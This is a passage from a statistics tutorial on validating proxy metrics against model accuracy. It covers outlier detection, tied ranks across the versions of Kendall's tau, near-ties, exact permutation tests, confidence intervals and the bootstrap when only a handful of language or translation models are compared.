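Mathur and colleagues also sorted the systems by human rating and computed r in a moving window of four. On German–English, BLEU had an r of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two windows share three systems. YiSi-2 reached a perfect correlation in some English–German windows. With so few systems of such similar quality, these swings are largely chance. Discarding models until only a handful of similar ones remain can remove the outlier's influence, but it leaves r too noisy to be reliable.

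Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, repeat the warning that outlier systems can inflate r arbitrarily and add that such systems often exist. They prefer pairwise accuracy. In the example, adding H raises pairwise accuracy from 48% to 61%, even though the proxy ranks the first seven models no better than before. But 61% is unlikely to be mistaken for an excellent result, as an r of 0.95 might be.

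### Finding outliers without removing the proxy's mistakes

To decide which systems were outliers, Mathur and colleagues used a rule based on medians. Applied to accuracies, it works as follows:

1. Find the median accuracy.
2. Take each model's absolute distance from the median, find the median of these distances, and multiply it by 1.483. The result is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The factor makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normal.
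3. Divide each model's distance from the median accuracy by the MAD, and flag the model if the result is above 2.5.

The eight accuracies in the example have a median of 72.5. Their median distance from it is 2, so the MAD is 2.97. H is 27.5 points below the median, or 9.3 times the MAD. The other seven are all within 1.2 times the MAD of the median.

The more familiar method, which counts standard deviations from the mean, would miss H. The mean of the eight accuracies is 69.5 and their standard deviation, with the usual n − 1 in the denominator, is 10.1. H is only 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, because its own score lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation. With eight models, no score can be more than 2.47 standard deviations from the mean, so a cutoff of 2.5 would never flag any of them.

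The rule deliberately uses only accuracy. Other methods flag points that are unusual on the two measures jointly, but such a point may be a case where the proxy is wrong. Suppose seven models have proxy scores from 60 to 66 and accuracies from 70% to 76% in the same order, so that r is 1. An eighth has an accuracy of 73% but a proxy score of 40, which lowers Pearson's r to 0.24. A joint method would probably remove the eighth model and restore an r of 1, even though that model is the best evidence that the proxy can fail badly. The median rule keeps it because its accuracy is at the median.

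The proxy can also give the wrong score to a model with unusual accuracy, as with the outlier on Gujarati–English. The median rule would remove that model and so hide the proxy's error. Mathur and colleagues therefore warn that reporting only the correlation computed without outliers "is not ideal".

The rule can also flag models that are hardly different from the rest. If five models have accuracies of 80.0, 80.1, 80.2, 80.3 and 81.0%, the MAD is 0.15 and the last model is more than 5 MADs from the median. On a test of 1,000 questions, a gap of 0.8 points could easily be noise. The researcher still has to look at a flagged model and decide what to do with it.

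### Similar r and rho do not rule out outliers

In the example with H, the large gap between r (0.95) and rho (0.33) is a clear warning, but there can still be a problem when the gap is small. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* takes the similarity of r and rho across its 16 models as a sign that no influential outliers inflate r while leaving rho low. The two differ most on AdvancedIF (0.91 and 0.84, as already mentioned) and by at most 0.02 on the other three benchmarks.

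A small gap between r and rho makes a single, very distant outlier less likely, but it doesn't rule out several weak models, because they can raise both coefficients. In the table below, the proxy and accuracy are uncorrelated within each group of weak models (r and rho are both 0), as they are within the first seven models.

| Weak models added to A–G | r | rho | tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
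| One, at proxy 40 and accuracy 45 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Four, close to that point | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Seven, close to that point | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Seven, each 8 points below one of A–G on both measures | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

In the last row, r and rho differ by only 0.05, even though the proxy separates the two groups but is useless within each of them.

If k of n models rank below all the others on both measures, and neither group has any relationship within it, then

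rho = 3k(n − k) / (n² − 1)

When k = 1, this equals the 3/(n + 1) from before. It is largest, about 0.75, when the groups are equal in size.

Saccenti found the same pattern in simulations. Adding one outlier to 100 unrelated observations could produce a large r but hardly changed rho. With more outliers, both coefficients rose and the difference between them shrank. In another simulation, two groups of 100 observations had correlations of 0.01 and 0.08 separately and 0.76 together. Merging groups can also hide a relationship. Two groups with an r of 0.72 each had a combined r of only 0.20 when one group was shifted on one of the two measures. This could happen with models if a proxy works within each of two model families but gives one family systematically higher scores.

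We can use the published scores to estimate how much weak models matter in the post-training study. On AdvancedIF, the proxy scores of 14 models range from 64.4 to 93.1, while Gemma3-4B scores 51.0 and Qwen2.5-7B scores 43.4. These two also score lowest on WritingBench, with 41.3 and 42.1, and the next lowest score is 50.1. If they are also the two weakest models after post-training, we can calculate from the published rho that the rho among the other 14 would be about 0.76 on AdvancedIF, down from 0.84 for all 16, and about 0.45 on WritingBench, down from 0.63.

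The result on AdvancedIF would hold up well. On WritingBench, where r and rho are almost identical, the proxy would be much less useful for choosing among the 14 stronger models than the published coefficients suggest. Checking this requires recomputing the coefficients without the two models, because comparing r with rho isn't enough.

### Recomputing without each model

The first step is to plot the models with the proxy on one axis and accuracy on the other. H and the two separate groups in the table above would be obvious. Mathur et al. and Saccenti both recommend a plot because very different patterns can give the same coefficient.

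The next check is leave-one-out, which removes each model in turn and recomputes the coefficient from the rest. For the eight models in the example, r is between 0.95 and 0.98 when any one of A to G is removed and 0 when H is removed, so the whole correlation depends on H.

Published checks of this kind usually give more reassuring results. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports an r of 0.98 between a diagnostic score and accuracy on a visual benchmark, across five variants of a vision-language model. When one variant is left out at a time, r stays between 0.969 and 0.996, so no single variant is responsible for the correlation. The paper still reports wide confidence intervals, because five models is a small sample even without an outlier.

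*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) shows a useful way to report the check. It correlates the size of 14 language models with a slope that describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get more severe, then lists rho and its p-value with each model removed in turn. It also names the model whose removal weakens the evidence most, Seed-OSS-36B, which is the largest of the 14 and has the highest share of severe errors. Without it, the correlation is still negative and statistically significant (p = 0.026).

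Leave-one-out can miss a cluster of weak models, as can comparing r with rho. If four weak models are close together, removing one leaves three that keep the correlation high. For the set with four weak models in the table above, r stays between 0.98 and 0.99 whichever model is left out. The median rule flags all four, but it flags none in either set with seven weak models, where they make up half the total.

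Removing whole groups of models helps with this. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which tests whether scores on translated benchmarks can stand in for scores on benchmarks written in the original language, has 29 models from 17 families. It removes each family in turn and refits its statistical model, which makes 119 refits across seven pairs of benchmarks. The proxy for one benchmark, SwedishFacts, did not reach significance in any refit, so no single family caused its failure. Researchers can also group models by size or age. If the plot shows a cluster of weak models, they should remove the whole cluster at once.

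### Does the weak model belong in the set?

If the correlation depends on a weak model, a researcher should keep that model in the test only if the proxy will be used on models like it. A team that uses the proxy to stop failed training runs early needs it to distinguish very bad models from better ones, so H belongs in the test, although one bad model is little evidence that the proxy would work on another. A team choosing between finished models with accuracies above 70% already knows that H is worse, and should judge the proxy by the other seven.

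*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) applies this idea to pairs. It evaluates metrics only on pairs of systems that researchers would realistically compare, meaning those whose metric scores are close. This removes the easy pairs without anyone having to decide which systems are outliers. (Restricting a set to strong or similar models also changes the coefficients in ways that a later section discusses.)

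A dataset from grammar correction shows why each outlier needs its own decision. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) reports human ratings of 15 versions of the same student essays: the uncorrected text, the output of 12 systems and two sets of human corrections. When judges rated whole sentences, 12 versions scored between −0.30 and 0.18. The uncorrected text scored −0.99, the output of GPT-3.5 scored 0.74, and a fluent human rewrite scored 0.99. The median rule flags all three.

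Metrics that score a system's edits will always rank the uncorrected text last because it contains no edits. This correct placing doesn't show how well they judge corrections, so there is a good case for leaving the uncorrected text out. That reasoning doesn't apply to the fluent rewrite and GPT-3.5, the two versions the judges liked best. M², a common edit-based metric, scores human corrections and GPT-3.5 lower than many of the other systems. Removing the top two versions would make M² look better by hiding this serious error.

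The write-up should give the coefficient with and without the outlier, name the model and explain why it is unusual. For the example, it could read: "r = 0.95 across eight models and 0.00 without H, an early baseline with 45% accuracy." If the team can measure a few more models, the most informative would be ones with accuracies between 45% and 70%, where the example has none. If these fall near the line connecting H to the other seven, the proxy tracks large differences in accuracy, even though it can't rank the seven strongest models.

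## When models tie

Two models tie when they have the same score on the proxy, on accuracy or on both. A test of 30 questions allows only 31 different accuracies, so models of similar quality often get the same score. Rounding creates more ties, for instance when a researcher copies whole percentages from a published table. Ties are also common on a saturated benchmark, where most models score close to 100%, and on one so hard that most score close to 0%.

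The table gives the approximate chance that two equally good models tie, if their right answers are independent. The last column gives the expected number of tied pairs among ten such models (45 pairs in total).

| Test | Accuracy of both models | Chance of a tie | Tied pairs among ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions | 70% | 11% | 5 |
| 500 questions | 70% | 3% | 1 |
| 500 questions, rounded to whole percentages | 70% | 14% | 6 |
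| 500 questions | 98% | 9% | 4 |

Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes ties more common than this.

Models can also tie on the proxy. They almost never tie on loss, which is measured to many decimal places. But if a language model acting as a judge gives each model one overall whole-number grade from 1 to 5, at least two of any six models will share a grade. Having the judge grade hundreds of answers from each model and averaging those grades removes most of these ties.

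### Six models with tied accuracies

Take six invented models on a very hard test:

| Proxy score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Accuracy rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Pearson's r needs no rule for ties. Equal values go into the formula like any others, and r is 0.90.

For Spearman's rho, tied models each get the average of the ranks they occupy. The two models at 10% occupy ranks 1 and 2, so both get 1.5, and the three at 12% occupy ranks 3, 4 and 5, so all get 4. Pearson's formula on these ranks gives 15/√(17.5 × 15) = 0.926. The shortcut formula with squared rank differences gives 1 − (6 × 2.5)/210 = 0.929, which is slightly too high. The error grows with the number of ties. If a proxy gave every model the same score and no two accuracies were equal, the shortcut would return 0.5 for any number of models. Pearson's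 formula would give 0/0, which is undefined.

Kendall's tau needs a rule because a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The proxy has no ties here, but four of the 15 pairs tie on accuracy: one at 10% and three at 12%. The other 11 pairs are concordant. Three versions of tau treat the four ties differently. Write C and D for the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, P for the number of all pairs, Tx for the pairs that tie on the proxy and Ty for the pairs that tie on accuracy (a pair that ties on both counts in each). Let n be the number of models and m the number of distinct values on whichever measure has fewer. Then

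tau-a = (C − D) / P

tau-b = (C − D) / √( (P − Tx)(P − Ty) )

tau-c = 2(C − D) / ( n²(m − 1)/m )

| Version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 11/15 | 0.73 |
| tau-b | 11/√(15 × 11) | 0.86 |
| tau-c | 22/(36 × 2/3) | 0.92 |
| Ties ignored | 11/11 | 1.00 |

The coefficient in the last row, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, is C − D divided by C + D. All four coefficients are equal when there are no ties. With ties, a value reported only as "Kendall's tau" could be anything from 0.73 to 1.00 for these six models.

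The versions rest on different ideas of what a tie means. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that statisticians have usually treated a tie as missing information, meaning that one item really is ahead of the other but the data do not show which. Under that view, tau-a is the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties. In the example, tau would be 1 if all four tied pairs turned out concordant and 0.47 if all four turned out discordant, and the average is 0.73. Tau-b instead corrects for the information lost to ties. It is also what the pair formula from the section on choosing a coefficient gives when a tied pair gets a sign of 0.

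Tau-b and tau-c can both reach 1 when there are ties, but under different conditions. Tau-b reaches 1 only if exactly the same models tie on the proxy and on accuracy. Tau-c can reach 1 when one measure has fewer levels than the other, provided the models are spread evenly over those levels.

### A judge with two grades

Corsi and Urbano say tau-a suits cases where one ranking is a reference and the question is how accurately the other reproduces it, while tau-b suits cases where neither ranking has priority. When someone tests a proxy, accuracy is the reference, which favors tau-a, and the choice between the two can change which proxy scores best.

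Suppose eight models all have different accuracies. A judge gives the four weaker models a 3 and the four stronger ones a 4. A second proxy gives every model a different score and ranks them in order of accuracy, except that it swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on.

| Proxy | Right | Wrong | Tied | tau-a | tau-b | tau-c | rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with two grades | 16 | 0 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
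| Proxy with swapped neighbors | 24 | 4 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The judge scores higher than the other proxy on tau-b and tau-c but lower on tau-a. Tau-a is the right measure for a researcher who must pick one model from each pair. The judge leaves 12 pairs undecided, and flipping a coin for those would give 22 correct choices out of 28 on average, or 79%, compared with 86% for the other proxy. The earlier formula for the share of correct pairs, (1 + tau)/2, gives the correct 79% with tau-a but 88% with tau-b.

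A researcher who can run the full test whenever the proxy ties two models might still prefer the judge, because it never orders a pair wrongly. The number of tied pairs is therefore worth reporting, since no version of tau shows it.

Ties in accuracy limit how high tau-a can go, but the limit is the same for every proxy tested on the same models, so it does not affect which one scores highest. On the six models of the first example, no proxy could score above 0.73. The limit does, however, make tau-a hard to compare between benchmarks. Stata's *spearman*, a manual entry that also covers Kendall's tau, has an example from a dataset of cars. The cars' repair ratings have so few levels that their tau-a with themselves is only 0.71, while their tau-b is 1.

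Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, compared six coefficients for when one measure has only a few ordered levels. They simulated pairs of variables with a known correlation, sorted one variable into equal-sized groups and applied various nonlinear transformations to the other. Spearman's rho stayed closest to the known correlation and varied least. This supports using rho to estimate the strength of an underlying relationship from coarse grades. It is weaker evidence for using rho to choose between models, because tau is lower than r for the same relationship even without ties, so judging coefficients by their closeness to r puts tau at a disadvantage.

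### What common software returns

Most software returns tau-b. SciPy, the scientific library for Python, computes tau-b by default and tau-c on request. It does not offer tau-a separately, because both equal tau-a when there are no ties. The statistics language R also computes tau-b when there are ties, according to the R Project's *Correlation, Variance and Covariance (Matrices)*. Three commercial packages compute tau-b too, according to SAS's *Kendall’s Tau-b Correlation Coefficient*, IBM's *NONPAR CORR* (a command in SPSS) and JMP's *Nonparametric Measures of Association* (2020).

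Stata is the exception. It shows both tau-a and tau-b for two variables, but its table of correlations among several variables shows only tau-a by default. Someone comparing five proxies in such a table would get 0.73 for the six-model example, while a colleague using Python would get 0.86.

Option names can also mislead. Lightning AI's *Kendall Rank Corr. Coef*, the documentation for a function in the machine-learning library TorchMetrics, lists tau-b as the default and "a" as another option. But its formula for "a" divides by C + D, which leaves out the ties, so it would give 1.00 for the six models instead of tau-a's 0.73. Tau-a can be calculated from the counts of pairs in a few lines of Python.

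Spearman's rho causes less trouble, since R, Stata and JMP all compute it as Pearson's r on ranks. Mistakes are more likely to come from the data than from the function. Two averages that should be equal can differ in the sixteenth decimal place because the computer added the numbers in a different order, and software that compares them exactly will then find no tie. Entering the number of right answers instead of a percentage avoids both this problem and ties created by rounding.

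Ties also affect p-values, the probability of a coefficient at least this far from zero if the two measures were unrelated. SciPy can calculate an exact p-value for tau only when there are no ties, and R's test function switches to an approximation if there are any, according to the R Project's *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples*. In a small sample, the approximation can change the conclusion. In that page's example of nine lots of canned tuna, the exact one-sided p-value for a positive tau is 0.060, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the approximate one is 0.048, below it. A permutation test, which recomputes the coefficient for every possible reordering of one measure, works with ties, and nine models have few enough orderings for a computer to try them all.

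### Ties in the translation contest

Deutsch and colleagues studied ties in data from the 2022 edition of WMT, the machine translation contest. Expert translators had marked the errors in each translation, and every translation without errors got the same score. For English–German, 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence tied. Among the metrics, GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks a language model for a score, gave equal scores to 70% of these pairs, while the trained metric Metric-X did so for 0.7%.

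The treatment of ties matters, for example, when six items have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, so it ties the same four items and misorders only the last pair. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so it orders the nine untied pairs correctly but also ranks the four tied items, which creates six wrong pairs if those items really are equal.

| Coefficient | First metric (1 pair wrong) | Second metric (6 pairs wrong) |
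|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| tau-c | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ties ignored | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

(The values of tau-c here use SciPy's formula. The published ones are half as large, because the formula in *Ties Matter* lacks the factor of 2.)

Tau-b is almost equal for the two metrics, while tau-a, tau-c and the version without ties favor the second. None of these versions of tau rewards a metric for correctly predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed the measure in the last row, the share of all pairs that the metric correctly orders or correctly ties.

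Deutsch and colleagues also found a way to game the contest, which calculated a coefficient across the systems for each source sentence and then averaged over sentences. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, r, rho and tau-b are all undefined, and the sentence drops out of the average. A metric that tied all the translations of a difficult sentence would therefore not be tested on it. When they sorted Metric-X's scores into a few wide buckets, its average tau-b rose by a large margin, although the scores held less information.

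This affected the real ranking even without deliberate cheating. On English–German, the metric MaTESe had a higher tau-b than Metric-X (0.281 to 0.270), but its average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences kept for MaTESe, Metric-X scored 0.296.

Giving credit for ties creates a problem for metrics with many decimals, which almost never predict ties. Deutsch and colleagues address this with tie calibration, which tries every observed difference between two metric scores as a threshold, treats smaller differences as ties, and keeps the threshold that gives the highest pairwise accuracy. The chosen threshold does not always work on new data. It transferred fairly well between the 2021 and 2022 data for English–German but not for Chinese–English, where the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%.

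The resulting scores also need a baseline. On English–German, a metric that scores every pair as a tie gets 53.4%, and the best real metric got 60.5%.

Almost all of these ties were between single translations. Deutsch and colleagues call ties between whole systems "very rare", and *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) ignores them as "extremely unlikely". A system's score is an average over hundreds of translations, so two systems seldom get exactly the same score. Similarly, two models seldom have exactly the same accuracy when it is measured on thousands of questions.

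Ties affect model comparisons when the test is short or saturated, or when a researcher calculates a coefficient across models for each question and then averages the coefficients. A model is either right or wrong on a single question, so if six of ten models are right, 21 of the 45 pairs tie. A proxy that gives every model a different score then cannot get a tau-b above 0.73, even if it ranks all six above the other four. If all ten are right, tau-b is undefined and the question drops out of the average.

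Credit for ties makes less sense for most of these comparisons than for translations. Two translations without errors may be equally good, but two models that both answer 21 of 30 questions correctly probably differ, and the test is too short to show it. A proxy that separates them may be right, so tau-a, which treats the order as unknown, is the safer choice. Tie calibration is also risky with few models, because a threshold fitted to few pairs would partly fit noise. The English–German data had about 120,000 pairs for choosing a threshold, while six models give only 15.

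### Near-ties

Exact ties are only the visible part of the problem. If a model answers N questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

√( p(1 − p)/N )

At 70% on 500 questions this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. For the difference between two such models it is √2 times as large, about 2.9 points, if their right answers are independent. If one model is truly a single point better than the other, it will come out ahead on about 62% of such tests, behind on 35% and exactly level on 3%. The order of two models one point apart is therefore mostly noise. (This concerns how the models would do on other questions of the same kind. If only these 500 questions matter, the order is simply what it is.)

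When two models answer the same questions, a more precise check uses only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly the square root of the number of these questions, divided by N. With two independent models at 70% accuracy, exactly one would be right on about 210 of 500 questions, which again gives a standard error of 2.9 points. With two versions of one model, that number might be only 25, with one version right on 15 and the other on 10. Their one-point difference then has a standard error of 1.0 point, which is still too large to settle the order.

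A researcher can leave near-ties in their observed order, declare them ties or exclude them. The earlier set of six models with swapped neighbors is a good test. Its accuracies were 41, 40, 61, 60, 81 and 80%, and the proxy got the three close pairs wrong and the other 12 right. Suppose the test had 500 questions, and compare this proxy with one that gets all 15 pairs right:

| Treatment of the three close pairs | Proxy that swaps them | Proxy that orders them correctly |
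|---|---|---|
| Leave the order | tau = 0.60 | tau = 1.00 |
| Declare ties in accuracy | tau-a = 0.80, tau-b = 0.89 | tau-a = 0.80, tau-b = 0.89 |
| Exclude the pairs | tau = 1.00 | tau = 1.00 |

Leaving close models in their measured order makes a good proxy look worse than it is, because noise lowers a correlation. If the models in each close pair are really equal, the difference between a tau of 0.60 and one of 1.00 is luck, and tau will average 0.80 over repeated tests. But the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold, and small real differences still count a little.

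Declaring ties removes the luck, and tau-a is then 0.80 for both proxies. But it discards any real difference within the close pairs, which biases the comparison against a proxy that can detect small improvements. It also doesn't produce a consistent ranking. With a threshold of 3 points, models at 70% and 72% tie, as do models at 72% and 74%, but the models at 70% and 74% don't. Deutsch and colleagues note the same limitation for their calibrated threshold. Tau can still be calculated pair by pair, but Spearman's rho can't, because it needs a rank for each model.

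Excluding close pairs makes the proxy look better because the remaining pairs are easier to rank. WMT for some years kept only pairs of translations with a large gap in human scores, because the order of the others was unreliable. A shorter test has larger standard errors, so more pairs are excluded and the proxy can appear to improve because the test got worse. If a researcher excludes pairs, the rule should depend on the gap in accuracy and never on whether the proxy ranked the pair correctly.

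For most checks, the best compromise is to keep the order as it is and report the close pairs separately. For the swapped set, the report could read: "tau = 0.60; the proxy ordered 12 of 12 pairs correctly where accuracy differed by more than 6 points, and 0 of 3 where it differed by 1 point." Six points is about twice the standard error of a difference on this test. Soft pairwise accuracy avoids the cutoff but needs the results for individual questions.

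## How much a handful of models can show

The standard errors in the previous section reflect which questions a test happens to contain. A correlation also depends on which models a researcher tests, and with few models it can vary a lot, as it did in the windows of four translation systems.

### Counting the possible orderings

For the five models A to E from the first section, r was 0.88, rho 0.80 and tau 0.60. If the proxy were unrelated to accuracy, each of the 5! = 120 ways of assigning the five accuracies to the models would be equally likely. An exact permutation test counts how many of the 120 give a coefficient at least as high as the observed one.

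For rho, the squared rank differences must add up to 4 or less. One ordering has a sum of 0, four have a sum of 2 (one pair of neighbors swapped) and three have a sum of 4 (two separate pairs of neighbors swapped), for a total of 8 orderings. For tau, an ordering may have at most two discordant pairs. One ordering has no discordant pairs, four have one and nine have two, for a total of 14. The same number of orderings are as extreme in the negative direction, so the two-sided p-value is twice the count divided by 120.

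| Coefficient | Orderings at least as high | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.88 | 4 | 0.07 |
| rho = 0.80 | 8 | 0.13 |
| tau = 0.60 | 14 | 0.23 |

Software usually reports a different p-value for r, one that assumes normally distributed data. It computes t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)), here 3.13, and compares it with a t-distribution with n − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom. The resulting p-value is 0.052.

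All these p-values come from the same five models, and none is below 0.05. A researcher who wrote down the expected sign beforehand can use a one-sided test, which halves the values in the table.

Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways. The order that matches accuracy perfectly and its exact reverse make up 2/24 = 0.083 of them, so no ranking of four models can reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05. The next table gives the smallest coefficient that reaches this threshold.

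| Models | r (normal theory) | rho (exact) | tau (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | impossible | impossible |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman’s Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, suggests that a test of this kind may be the best way to check whether rho differs from zero. The test needs no assumption about the distribution of the scores and is valid for any number of models. But a useful proxy needs more than a nonzero correlation. With ten models, a tau of 0.51 passes the test, even though the proxy puts 24% of pairs in the wrong order.

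### An interval for the coefficient

A confidence interval gives the range of true coefficients that are compatible with the data. The standard method for Pearson's r is Fisher's. The sampling distribution of r is lopsided near 1, so the method first stretches the scale:

1. Convert r to z = ½ ln( (1 + r)/(1 − r) ).
2. Compute the standard error of z, which is 1/√(n − 3).
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval.
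4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

For r = 0.80 with eight models, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 1/√5 = 0.45. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.98. Converted back to r, it runs from 0.22 to 0.96, so the proxy could be anywhere from nearly useless to nearly perfect.

| Models | 95% interval for r = 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
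| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

In simulations with normal data, *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) found that Fisher's interval contained the true value about as often as it should at every sample size. The interval can't be computed for three models, because its standard error then divides by zero. It is also less reliable when the data are not normal, such as when one model is far behind the rest. *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap* (DelosReyes and Padilla, 2021) reviews simulations with 10 to 80 observations in which the interval missed a nonzero true correlation too often when both variables were non-normal. More data made this worse, because the standard error in step 2 is wrong for such data at any sample size.

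For Spearman's rho, the usual approach keeps Fisher's four steps and changes the standard error. Ruscio compares three formulas for its square, the variance of z. Applied to a rho of 0.80 with eight models, they give these intervals:

| Formula | Variance of z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fieller, Hartley and Pearson | 1.06/(n − 3) | 0.19 to 0.96 |
| Caruso and Cliff | 1/(n − 2) + z/(6n + 4√n) | 0.25 to 0.96 |
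| Bonett and Wright | (1 + rho²/2)/(n − 3) | 0.09 to 0.97 |

Bonett and Wright's formula worked best for strong correlations, where the other two gave intervals that were too narrow. But they tested it on samples of 25 to 200, and Caruso and Cliff tested theirs on 10 to 200, so using either formula on eight models is an extrapolation. Ruscio also replaces the 1.96 with a larger value from the t-distribution, which is 2.45 for eight models. With that change, Bonett and Wright's interval runs from −0.16 to 0.98 and includes zero. When the formulas give conflicting results like this, the exact test can be used to judge whether the correlation differs from zero, and the interval is a rough guide to what other values are plausible.

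Two other simulation studies suggest what to expect with so few models. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends Fisher's transformation for rank coefficients, mainly because intervals without it were less accurate in smaller samples with strong correlations. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) simulated count data and found that with ten observations and a true correlation of 0.5 or less, nearly every method gave 95% intervals for rho with an average width above 1, more than half the full range from −1 to 1.

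The pairs of models used to calculate Kendall's tau are not independent, because one odd model can put several pairs in the wrong order. Eight models make 28 pairs, and each model appears in seven of them. If the proxy orders 23 pairs correctly, tau is 0.64 and the share of correct pairs is 82%. The usual formula for a percentage treats the pairs as independent and gives an interval from 68% to 96%, which is too narrow. Fieller, Hartley and Pearson's approximation applies Fisher's z transformation to tau and uses a variance of 0.437/(n − 4), where n is the number of models. It gives an interval for tau from 0.11 to 0.89, which corresponds to between 56% and 94% of pairs in the correct order.

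### What the bootstrap does with five models

The bootstrap replaces these formulas with resampling. It draws n models at random from the n available, allowing repeats, computes the coefficient, and does this thousands of times. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Five models allow 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, few enough to list. Only 120 of them contain all five models. Another 300, or 9.6%, contain just two different models. Two points always lie on a straight line, so r is exactly 1 or −1 in these draws. For models A to E, r is 1 in 240 of them and −1 in the other 60.

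The percentile interval for r therefore ends at exactly 1, even though the correlation cannot be 1 when the five points do not lie on a line. It starts at 0.56 rather than −1 because the 60 draws with r = −1 are only 1.9% of the total, just under the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end. With a third discordant pair, there would be 90 such draws, and the interval would start at −1. Fisher's interval for the same five models is −0.03 to 0.99.

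Simulations confirm that the bootstrap is unreliable here. DelosReyes and Padilla describe a 1987 experiment with samples of 5 to 60, in which percentile bootstrap intervals were narrower than Fisher's and gave too many false positives even with normal data. In their own simulations, the percentile bootstrap was still not accurate enough with 20 observations when both variables were skewed. A version that corrects for bias and skew (BCa) did better, but only for moderate skew. Ruscio found that BCa intervals for rho were usually at least as good as those from the formulas on data with a few ordered categories, but his smallest samples had 25 observations.

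At ten models or fewer, the exact test and a Fisher-type interval are the better choice.

### Intervals from 2026

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran 14 openly available reasoning models on four benchmarks and measured how closely the models' ranking on one benchmark matched their ranking on another, which amounts to testing one benchmark as a proxy for the other. They compared rankings by accuracy and by efficiency (correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens), and gave bootstrap intervals for rho. Four of their six benchmark pairs are below.

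| Benchmarks | rho for accuracy | rho for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad and ZebraLogic | 0.35 (−0.25 to 0.88) | 0.50 (−0.10 to 0.94) |
| ProofWriter and ZebraLogic | 0.29 (−0.30 to 0.76) | 0.58 (0.14 to 0.88) |
| CogniLoad and GSM8K | 0.59 (0.04 to 0.93) | 0.88 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| GSM8K and ZebraLogic | 0.78 (0.57 to 0.92) | 0.42 (−0.09 to 0.83) |

CogniLoad and ZebraLogic both contain logic puzzles. The rho of 0.35 between them suggests a weak relationship, but with only fourteen models, the interval runs from slightly negative to very strong.

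Kaiser and colleagues conclude that efficiency usually carries over better than accuracy, with a median rho of 0.64 against 0.34, and note that the intervals are wide. The intervals in each row overlap, but that alone doesn't show the two coefficients are equal, because both come from the same 14 models and tend to rise and fall together. To compare two proxies, a researcher should resample the models repeatedly, compute both coefficients each time and look at the interval for their difference.

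Fewer models are enough when the coefficient is very high. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) built small versions of text search benchmarks. Their model rankings agreed with those of three full benchmarks at a rho of 0.973 to 0.983. Even if a comparison had included only ten models, Bonett and Wright's interval for 0.973 would run from about 0.85 to just under 1.

### Models from the same family

Every method so far treats the models as independent draws, but they rarely are. Developers release models in several sizes, and others fine-tune them or train new models on their output. The 14 models above come from a set of 17 openly available ones, of which four are distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output), four belong to the Qwen3 family and three to the Phi-4 family.

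If someone adds two near-copies of each of the models A to E, the coefficients stay the same, but the p-value for r = 0.88 drops from 0.05 to about 0.00002 because the software counts 15 models instead of five. The copies add no information about whether the proxy works on other models.

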